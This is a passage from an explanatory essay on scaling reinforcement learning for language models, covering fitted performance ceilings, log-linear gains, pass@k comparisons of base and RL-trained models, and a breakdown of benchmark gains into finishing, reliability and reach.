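Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice at a time in a simple baseline. Replacing DAPO's update formula with either of two newer ones, CISPO and GSPO, raised the fitted ceiling by a large margin. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the importance ratio described earlier. Calculating the last layer at higher precision reduced this mismatch and also raised the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61. A low ceiling can therefore result from a numerical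 error and does not necessarily mean that the model has nothing left to learn.

Other choices mostly changed how fast performance approached its ceiling. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the whole batch's, or not dividing them gave similar results, so the choice between GRPO's and Dr. GRPO's versions of this step mattered little here. The study is inconsistent about some choices. According to the main text, asynchronous training of the kind Xiaomi uses reaches about the same ceiling faster, but according to an appendix, it also raises the ceiling.

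The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and restored the old settings one at a time. This time, no single change moved the ceiling by more than the margin of error, which they estimated at 0.02 from three identical runs. Even removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the choices seem to prevent the same kinds of instability, so removing one does little harm while the others are in place.

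Some larger changes still raised the ceiling of the full recipe:

| Setup | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts, about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batches 2.7 times as large | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and larger batches slowed progress at first, so a developer who compared the setups after a short run would have picked the wrong one. Each change eventually produced a gain of 0.035, which is not far above the margin of error. Model size made the biggest difference, and the larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the RL compute.

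In *How to scale RL* (2025), a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert welcomed the study but noted that it doesn't cover how the curves change with different training data or how to choose the best base model. He regards the curves as a way to get the most out of a given base model, and as less fundamental than the scaling laws of pretraining.

### A straight line on a logarithmic axis

Some developers report a different shape. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report of June 2026, describes "long, log-linear performance improvement" from RL. Log-linear means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so the scores form a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A straight line has no ceiling, but both descriptions can fit the same run.

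The table shows the example above at successive triplings of compute, alongside a straight line through the first three points for comparison.

| Compute | Curve with a ceiling | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C_mid / 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C_mid | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 × C_mid | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 × C_mid | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 27 × C_mid | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Over a ninefold range of compute around its midpoint, a curve with a ceiling is practically the same as a log-linear one. A developer who stops within that range can honestly report a log-linear gain, and only a longer run would reveal the ceiling.

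*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried this by fitting both laws to two real RL runs of a Qwen3 model and then continuing training to nearly twice the compute. The laws could be told apart only in the continuation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were also more reliable for mathematics benchmarks than for coding and planning.

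Microsoft's climb may also have stayed straight because it came from several RL runs on successive models. RL began from a pretrained and mid-trained model that had not been trained on worked reasoning. The limit on each attempt started at 8,000 tokens and doubled in stages to 128,000. When a run collapsed or a new base model became available, Microsoft AI used about a million successful rollouts from the earlier RL for SFT on a pretrained and mid-trained model, then resumed RL from the result.

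In the ScaleRL formula, a longer token limit or a better base model can raise the ceiling, A. If the developer raises it whenever progress slows, a series of curves that each flatten can look like a single straight climb. Microsoft AI also averaged each plotted score over three neighboring checkpoints, which smooths the line further. The climb is a real achievement of the development process, but it isn't evidence that RL on a fixed model improves without limit. The finished model scores 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that Microsoft AI used to track the climb, so that score has almost no room left to rise.

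### The price of each further gain

When gains are log-linear, compute must grow tenfold for each equal improvement in performance. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this makes RL an inefficient way to improve models. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the model's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute, which the model uses when answering, raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, shows a roughly similar trend, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

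Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, matching that step would take a million times more RL compute.

RL nevertheless improved performance cheaply at first because developers had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

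The million-fold figure is the product of several rough estimates, so their errors compound. The research group Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord reads his slopes off a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. The November 2025 version of Ord's essay already included a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, which addresses the missing numbers but not the small number of points. Epoch AI adds that the slope depends on the algorithm. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's, although at much smaller scale than o1. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold per year. But it agrees with Ord that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting models make good use of longer answers, which users then pay for each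 time.

Ord linked the flat slope to the small amount of information RL gets from each unit of compute. Commenting on the online version of the essay, *How well does RL scale?*, a reader named Jacob pointed out that if RL were 10,000 times less efficient throughout, its curve would lie further to the right on a logarithmic axis but be just as steep. For the slope to be flatter, efficiency has to fall as training goes on.

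Ord accepted this and suggested that longer attempts were part of the explanation. When DeepSeek trained R1, the average attempt grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone halves the slope of performance against the logarithm of compute. The rising compute per step in Xiaomi's run looks like a milder case of the same effect.

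Ord's numbers come from OpenAI models of 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to how much compute a newer recipe needs. It is harder to dispute that none of these curves becomes steeper and stays that way. One would expect sustained steepening if a better model kept reducing the compute needed for further gains from RL.

### From the curve to the claim

A smooth rise in performance doesn't by itself distinguish self-improvement from ordinary training. Pretraining on other people's text isn't usually called self-improvement, yet in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of curve, an S-shape with a ceiling, to describe how the best attainable benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute.

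The update rule can also produce a regular curve on its own. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a formula for the training reward from a simplified model of GRPO, and the formula closely fits runs with three models. In Dr. GRPO, for example, the size of the update from a task depends on p(1 − p), where p is the task's success rate. If p grew in proportion to this quantity, it would follow an S-curve even if the model did not get better at learning. It would rise slowly while successes are rare, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

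Improving on held-out problems from the training dataset doesn't guarantee improving on other benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising.

A ceiling is more informative because it counts against compounding within the run. Each of the 7,400 steps in the longest ScaleRL run started from the model the previous step produced. The later scores stayed on the curve fitted to the first half of the run, but they should have risen above it if better models had kept learning faster.

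The ceiling is not evidence against compounding from one run to the next, because the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and both can change between runs. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models that predict text better after pretraining also score higher after the same amount of RL. Harder tasks might also provide a signal when the old ones no longer do. But a higher ceiling is evidence of compounding only if the previous model, and not just extra spending, made the new base model or tasks better or cheaper.

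If gains compounded, each equal improvement in performance would take fewer GPU-hours than the last, for example 1,000, then 800, then 640. With compute on a logarithmic axis, such a curve bends sharply upwards. But an upward bend alone doesn't show compounding, because every S-curve has one before its midpoint on such an axis. In the example with B = 1, the curve looks steepest at C_mid, yet an additional GPU-hour there improves performance only a quarter as much as the first one did. This is because the logarithmic axis stretches the early part of training and compresses the later part.

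Even a real acceleration can be temporary. When B is greater than 1, the gain per GPU-hour grows at first and then shrinks. The published fit for the longest ScaleRL run implies that the growth lasted until about 5,000 GPU-hours, when the model had made a fifth of its eventual gain. A developer who stopped there could have mistaken the start of an S-curve for compounding. To suggest compounding, the acceleration would have to continue well beyond this early phase and appear again in later rounds with the same staff and equipment.

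Benchmark scores, being capped at 100%, would hide it even then. Suppose a model's ability, measured as the logarithm of its odds of success, rises by 1, then 1.2, then 1.44, so that each gain is a fifth larger than the last. Starting from a score of 50%, the model reaches 73%, 90% and 97%. The gains in points are 23, 17 and 7, and growing improvement looks like a slowdown. (This can't fully explain the ScaleRL curve, which flattens at about 65%, far below the limit.)

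Some measures have no such limit. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in two game environments and ranked them with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Two agents play the same set of game levels, and whichever earns more on a level wins it. Elo rose log-linearly with compute in both games, by about 241 points per tenfold increase in one and 224 in the other, and the fitted line predicted the Elo scores of larger runs well. The average game score did not extrapolate reliably. On the usual Elo scale, a 224-point lead means that the stronger agent wins about 78% of the time. Because each further gain of this size takes ten times as much compute, the gain per unit of compute falls as compute grows.

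*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) measures how many steps ahead small language models learn to look without writing the steps out. This lookahead has no built-in maximum either, but its growth also slowed. One model reached a lookahead of 75, with a fitted ceiling of about 82, and going from 70 to 75 took 42% of the training compute.

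## Does RL solve problems the base model cannot?

The ScaleRL curves and Xiaomi's DeepSWE scores measure how often single attempts succeed. They don't show whether RL only sharpened the model, making it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, or also taught it to solve problems it had always failed. The difference matters for self-improvement because sharpening alone stops producing gains once the model is reliable on everything it could already do. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem before and after RL, but researchers still dispute their answer.

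### The base model catches up

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other groups had trained with RL. They also tested coding models and a model for problems involving pictures. Each model typically made 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The RL models were ahead with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

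Two imaginary problems show how this can happen:

| | Easier problem, success per attempt | Harder problem, success per attempt | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.155 | 0.96 |
| RL model | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the easier problem and has a 0.92 chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving the harder one. The RL model never solves the harder one, so its average over the two problems can't rise above 0.50, and the base model is ahead from k = 8 onwards. The RL model is still much better for anyone who needs a single answer.

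The same pattern appears in results for individual problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23 at least once before RL and 19 at least once after it. It had already solved all 19 before RL. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, one was solved only after RL and four were solved only before it.

Longer training lowered pass@256 further. When Yue and colleagues ran GRPO themselves, pass@1 on 821 test problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 steps and to 28.3% after 450. Pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%, so the last 300 steps lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points while raising pass@1 by 3.2. But in a comparison of six RL algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256.

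Pass@k can detect new abilities when they exist. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. In a conference talk, Yue and colleagues also reported a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a much stronger model trained purely with RL, which showed the same pattern as the other RL-trained models.

They conclude that the reasoning of current RL models was already present in their base models. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on pass@k. It comes partly from measuring the probability that the base model assigns to the RL model's answers, which they did for only two AIME problems.

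### Do the curves really cross?

Pass@k values at neighboring k come from the same attempts, so a few unusual problems can make two curves cross by chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) therefore counts a crossing as real only if the RL model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, after correcting for testing every k at once.

Yang applied this standard to four of the model pairs that Yue and colleagues had used. All four pairs of curves visibly crossed, between k = 25 and k = 74, but only one met the standard, and only narrowly. The other crossings may still be real, because even 1,000 problems with 256 attempts at each can be too few to detect a small loss. For two other pairs of models, each with a loss of about one point, Yang estimates that a test of this size would detect the loss 21% of the time for one pair and 63% for the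 other.

A tight token budget can also make the base model look less capable than it is. DeepScaleR, an RL model with 1.5 billion parameters, never fell behind its base model when attempts were limited to 8,000 tokens. The base model ran out of tokens in 31% of its attempts at that limit, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR. With 32,000 tokens, hardly any attempts ran out, and the base model overtook DeepScaleR by a statistically significant margin.

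Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set and gave four RL models and their base models 128 attempts at each problem, with the larger budget. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models scored about 2 points below their base models. Neither 7-billion-parameter model fell significantly behind its base model; one scored 0.8 points higher and the other 0.1 points lower. Size may not explain the difference, since the models were also trained differently.

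The clearest evidence for a real loss comes from four GRPO runs that Yang started from the same small Qwen model. On 3,000 new problems, all four fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096.

These losses come from only 2% to 3% of the problems that a base model could solve. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. It finished nearly all its attempts at the lost problems but kept giving the same wrong answer, often the one the base model had already favored. Other problems that had been just as hard became several times easier. On average, RL helped with hard problems too, so the harder problem in the table above is an exception.

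RL can change the success rates of equally hard problems differently, partly because of how the model's mistakes are distributed. Suppose the base model gets each of two problems right 10% of the time. On the first, the remaining 90% all goes to a single wrong answer, while on the second it is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, a simple form of sharpening, lowers the success rate to 1% on the first problem and raises it to 53% on the second. A verifier's rewards push against the wrong answer, but only if at least one rollout in the group succeeds.

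The problems a model seems to learn to solve through RL are often ones the base model could already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before a short RL run but solved afterwards. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives the base model credit for lucky answers. For example, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 64%.

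Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. It uses the pass@k formula with this smaller number of successes. In the earlier example of 16 rollouts with 4 right answers, pass@4 was 0.73. If only one of those four had correct reasoning, CoT-Pass@4 would be 0.25.

Wen and colleagues compared a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with the version that DAPO's developers had trained from it with RL. The base model caught up as usual under ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K up to K = 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because it came out after the base model's training data had been collected. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks because the base model soon found sound solutions too, and the RL model showed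 no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues' result depends on an 8-billion-parameter model that graded the reasoning. They had it check each attempt several times and reviewed some of the grades by hand, but its grades could still be biased toward the RL model's tidier writing. Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest AIME problems by hand and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems their base model had solved and four of the six their RL model had solved. Their models were smaller, but the check suggests that luck doesn't explain all of the base model's success. Luck matters even less in coding.

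Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of 0.90 − 0.26 = +0.64, and flawed ones 0.10 − 0.26 = −0.16, so training favors sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. But the argument only works if the model already reasons soundly some of the time. Training then makes sound reasoning more common, which is still sharpening.

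A base model can also look weak at large k because of the test settings. Some models have a setting that makes them reason at length before they answer. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), 100 steps of RL appeared to improve a model's results at large k much more with this setting off than with it on. With the setting on and 16,000 tokens per attempt, the base model solved nearly as many problems at large k as the RL model. RL still raised pass@1 by 7.2 points, shortened the answers by a quarter and reduced the share that ran out of tokens from 9.6% to 1.6%. Wen and colleagues used a different model, so this doesn't refute their result, but a fair comparison has to test the base model in its best mode.

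### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case that Yue and colleagues stopped too early. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarizes its argument as being that long training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one field, such as mathematics, and had ended before real exploration could begin.

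Chen Yang's test included ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 1,060 competition problems, it was 11.4 points ahead of its base model at k = 1 but 2.1 points behind at k = 128. The base model overtook it somewhere between k = 12 and k = 63. Prolonged training therefore did not prevent the loss in competition mathematics, though the model might still have gained new abilities in other fields. On two sets of coding problems, Yang found no significant loss when attempts could be 8,000 tokens long.

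Other studies suggest that expansion happens early. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, pass@1,024 rose at first and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. How much RL appears to expand a model's abilities also depends partly on what an earlier stage has already taught it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, SFT raised pass@32 and RL then slightly reduced it.

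The choice of training problems also affects the result. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts before RL. Some became solvable during ordinary training, even when overall pass@256 fell. The study then restricted training to problems of one difficulty at a time. Training on problems with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's. (The study presumably sorted problems using earlier rollouts, since GRPO learns nothing from a group with no successes.) Training on easier problems could lower pass@256, and the drop seems to come from practice on problems the model has already mastered.

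Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a difficulty schedule around this idea. Each round has three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A stronger teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solves rarely or not at all, and the model learns from them by SFT.
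3. The model then goes through ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

After three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the five base models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, 226 of 538 previously unsolved test problems became solvable, and 38 that had been solvable no longer were.

This is the largest gain at high k in any of the mathematics studies, but RL alone didn't produce it. Cai and colleagues compare only the base model, plain RL and the full method, so it's unclear how much the teacher's solutions contributed. Some of the base models also scored suspiciously low. In this study, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning solves only 15% of the problems in MATH500, a fairly easy benchmark, on its first attempt. Many of its attempts probably ran out of tokens or gave the answer in the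 wrong format, and a few good examples could fix that without teaching any new mathematics.

### Tasks that take several steps

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that a model can learn more from RL on tasks that require tools than on mathematics problems. A mathematics problem includes all the information needed to solve it, while an agent using tools has to find information and decide what to do next based on what it finds. The paper's measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may interact with its environment at most T times.

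They define *capability expansion* as the RL agent solving at least one problem that the base agent can't solve with any number of attempts. *Efficiency improvement* means that both can solve a problem, but the RL agent succeeds in a larger share of its attempts.

The experiment used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a search tool. Training covered 200 questions of two types. Comparison questions need two separate searches, for example one for each of two people. Bridge questions need two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed it. Mathematics problems without search served as a control. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each type the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches where search was available.

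| Type | Base | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL | After SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

On bridge questions, the RL agent did slightly worse than the base agent with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better from about four attempts, the opposite of the crossover Yue and colleagues found. In all five questions that the RL agent newly solved, the base agent had found the right first paragraph but failed to use it for a useful second search.

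If each of the six bridge questions whose result changed had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. For both types of search question together, the split is 10 to 2, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 4% of the time. But SFT on search questions raised the mathematics score by five problems without any mathematics training, a larger gain than RL produced on either type of search question. The effect of RL may well be real, but one model and 300 test problems can't establish it.

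Sixty-four attempts also cannot show that the base agent would never succeed. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift towards strategies that the base agent already used. Under their strict definition, the gain would count as efficiency improvement if those strategies ever led the base agent to the right answer.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) reports much larger gains. A *Markov state* is a description of the current situation with everything needed to choose the next action, such as the current board in a puzzle. Language models usually get the starting position and a growing list of their own moves, so they have to work out the current board. Yuan and Xie instead gave the model only the updated board at each step.

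They tested this on sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes to marked squares) and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs). The base models had already gone through a short round of SFT on each puzzle. The table gives pass@128 in percent before and after RL.

| Puzzle and model | Model sees its past moves | Model sees the current board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku, Qwen3-4B | 98 → 97 | 100 → 98 |
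| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 22 → 4 | 28 → 81 |
| Futoshiki, Qwen3-4B | 5 → 7 | 11 → 85 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 23 → 0 | 99 → 94 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | 37 → 1 | 14 → 93 |
| Futoshiki, Qwen2.5-3B | 94 → 84 | 98 → 96 |

When the model saw only past moves, RL reduced pass@128 in five of the six cases. When it saw the current board, pass@128 rose sharply in all three cases where it had room to rise. Seeing the board helps because many different histories lead to the same board, and the model needs to learn what to do there only once. In a puzzle with four possible moves, ten moves make about a million different histories.

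These gains of 53 to 79 points are far too large to be noise, and they did not come from a teacher's solutions during RL. But the setting is artificial. Yuan and Xie didn't let the model write out any reasoning, because it would then have tracked the board in its own text, and during testing a separate model predicted each new board. The experiment shows that RL can expand what a model solves when the input makes the task easier to learn, and that RL does not always cause the losses seen in other studies. It is still unknown whether the same change would help a model that can reason in writing. Coding agents already have part of the benefit, since they can reread the current version of a file.

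### Pass@k as a test

No number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. After 256 failed attempts, one can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 1.2%, as Cai and colleagues calculate. After 64 failures, the limit is 4.6%. And since even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, no model could ever meet the strict definition of capability expansion, taken literally. (Yue and colleagues and Chen Yang exclude the least likely tokens at each step, a common practice that makes some solutions truly impossible, but only because of the sampling settings.)

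A solution that appears once in a million attempts is of no practical use. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a million attempts at a single problem take 10 billion tokens, about as much text as three steps of Xiaomi's run. If RL raised the success rate to one in two, the model would have a new ability as far as its users were concerned, even though the change would technically only be sharpening.

Sharpening and expansion therefore differ only in degree, and the line between them depends on k, the number of attempts the base model gets. A claim of expansion means little unless it states k. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs 69 attempts for an even chance of solving it, while one that succeeds one time in a million needs about 690,000. Cai and colleagues count a problem as new if 256 attempts failed, whereas *What Outcome RL Buys* by Yang requires only eight finished attempts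 that were all wrong.

The average also hides changes on individual problems. If a model gains ten problems and loses ten, its pass@k stays the same. A more informative measure is *reach*, the part of a gain that comes from problems the base model did not solve in a fixed number of attempts, minus the part lost on problems that only the base model solved. It is also best to report gains and losses separately, and to repeat the attempts because a problem with a success rate near 1/k may be solved in one set of k attempts and not in the next by chance.

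A large k also helps in practice only if someone can recognize the successful attempt. A programmer with a good test suite can do this automatically, but a user with an open research question usually can't. For that user, a reliable model is more useful than one that is right once in 256 attempts.

### New abilities and self-improvement

Expansion in the practical sense occurs under particular conditions. In the clearest cases, extra information made success on hard problems frequent enough for RL to reinforce it. Yuan and Xie supplied the current board, and Cai and colleagues a teacher's solutions. Search results may have played a similar role for Zhai and colleagues' agent. This fits the theory that exploration depends on coverage. Longer training has no such consistent effect. The trillion-parameter model improved early and then stopped improving, and Yue and colleagues' runs lost coverage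 as training continued.

A model can gain a new ability without self-improvement, for example by learning a method from a teacher's solutions rather than from its own attempts. A model that only becomes more reliable through RL on its own rollouts still meets the weakest meaning of self-improvement. The Markov-state models meet it too, and they gained new abilities, although people wrote the puzzles and their rules.

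Expansion matters for compounding because each newly solvable problem gives the next round something to learn from. Sharpening can do this too. If the success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 10%, the share of 16-rollout groups with both successes and failures rises from 15% to 81%. So a base model's pass@256 is not a fixed limit on what repeated rounds of training could achieve.

Over three rounds, Cai and colleagues counted how many of 1,948 training problems each of three models could not solve in 256 attempts. For one Qwen model, the count fell from 113 to 41 in the first round, then rose to 43 and 45. For another, it went from 61 to 49, 46 and 51. Only the third kept improving, from 88 to 71, 58 and 48, and it solved fewer additional problems each time, although the teacher wrote more solutions for it in every round. These shrinking gains give no sign that the model was getting better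 at learning, but they don't rule it out, because the remaining problems were the hardest.

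## What a higher benchmark score consists of

RL often raises pass@1 by ten points or more, but it rarely lets a model solve problems that the base model never solves. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang divides the gain into three parts. After RL, a model may finish more of its attempts within the token budget, be right more often when it finishes, or solve problems that the base model could not.

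### Finishing, reliability and reach

Let f be the share of attempts that finish within the budget, and q the share of finished attempts that are right. Then pass@1 = f × q, and the change from the base model to the RL model splits into

- finishing: F = (f_RL − f_base) × q_RL
- reliability: P = f_base × (q_RL − q_base).

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Base model | RL model |
| --- | --- | --- |
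| Attempts that finish | 60% | 80% |
| Finished attempts that are right | 70% | 75% |
| Pass@1 | 42% | 60% |

Finishing contributes 0.20 × 0.75, or 15 points, and reliability contributes 0.60 × 0.05, or 3 points. Five sixths of the RL model's lead therefore comes from reaching an answer in time, although the lead makes it look far better at the subject. If both models had enough tokens to finish every answer and their accuracy on finished answers stayed the same, the lead would shrink from 18 points to 5.

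This calculation can hide a gain in reliability. The attempts that only the RL model finishes tend to be on harder problems, which lowers its accuracy on finished attempts. Yang therefore also calculates *matched* reliability, using only problems where both models finish at least seven of eight attempts.

For reach, a problem again counts as unsolved by a model if all eight attempts finish with wrong answers. Reach is then

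The RL model's gain in benchmark score over the base model is the difference between two sums, divided by the number of problems. The first sum adds up the RL model's success rates on the problems the base model left unsolved. The second, which is subtracted from the first, adds up the base model's success rates on the problems the RL model left unsolved.

Suppose that, out of 100 problems, the RL model solves two that the base model failed in all 8 attempts, one in 4 of 8 attempts and the other in 2 of 8. The base model solves one problem that the RL model failed in all 8 attempts, and does so in 2 of 8. Reach is (0.50 + 0.25 − 0.25) / 100, or half a percentage point. The subtraction corrects for bad luck, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang removes reach from the other two parts so that all three add up to the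 total change.

### Twenty models before and after RL

Yang applied this to 20 RL models released by various groups, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and compared each with the model it started from. The starting models already reasoned at length, largely because of distillation from stronger models. The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500, which has 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Another 671 physics problems and 276 recent contest problems served as checks.

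With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the budget accounted for 82% of the change in pass@1 (92% on MATH-500 and 71% on physics). Unfinished attempts get no reward, so a model under a tight limit can get more reward just by finishing in time.

The 82% includes losses as well as gains, because RL sometimes makes attempts longer. When developers allow long attempts in training, models learn to write more and so finish less often under a tight token limit. Three of the models scored below their base models on physics with a 16,000-token limit, but not with the longer limits used in their own training.

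Yang tested whether the base models lacked time or knowledge by giving them 64,000 tokens on problems where RL had improved both the score and how often the model finished its answer.

| Budget at which Yang picked the problems | RL model at that budget | Base model at that budget | Base model with 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 tokens | 68% | 44% | 80% |
| 8,000 tokens | 65% | 38% | 59% |

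The base model therefore already had most of the ability it appeared to lack. The gain still saves money, because a user of the base model would have to pay for up to 16 times as many tokens.

Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with limits at which their base models already finished 93% to 100% of physics attempts. Reliability on physics rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more attempts added only 0.2. Matched reliability also rose in all 16, and in 12 the rise was larger than chance would explain. Nearly all the developers who disclosed their training data had used at most about 1% physics. The models had trained on mathematics and became somewhat more reliable at physics, so the gain isn't confined to the kind of problem they were rewarded for solving.

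To see whether new insights explained this reliability, Yang examined 40 problems that the base model had solved in one to four of eight attempts and the RL model had solved more often. In 12 of them, the right and wrong attempts differed only in the form of the answer or in the grading. In the others, a language model identified 26 steps that had made the difference between right and wrong attempts. All 26 also appeared in the base model's attempts, which is not very surprising because it had solved each of these problems at least once. But for 17 of the 26 steps, the base model took the step even in its wrong attempts and didn't carry it through.

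Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also examined 144 cases in which an RL model had solved a physics problem that its base model got wrong eight times. In 121 of these cases, the base model got 56 more attempts, and in 87 it then solved the problem. Of the other 34, the difference disappeared in 22 when both models tried again, and in nine the answers differed only in form, which left three real differences. A reading of the 23 cases without the extra attempts found two more, for a total of five out of 144, or 3.5%.

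These results come from physics and mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and from base models that distillation had already improved. They may not hold for coding agents or for RL applied directly to a pretrained model. The definition of reach is also strict, since it excludes every problem on which the base model ran out of tokens even once. Problems that the base model never got right but sometimes left unfinished account for about a tenth of the gain where token limits were high and a third where they were low. Even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of these problems that the RL models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise the reach of one model, the second version of ProRL, to 6.7 points, but the others would stay at about 2 points or less.

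Yang's own small RL run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, suggests that the effect of a reward can be limited to the problems used in training. Repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but didn't improve results on 293 other hard problems or on the test set.

### Rewards that contain no information

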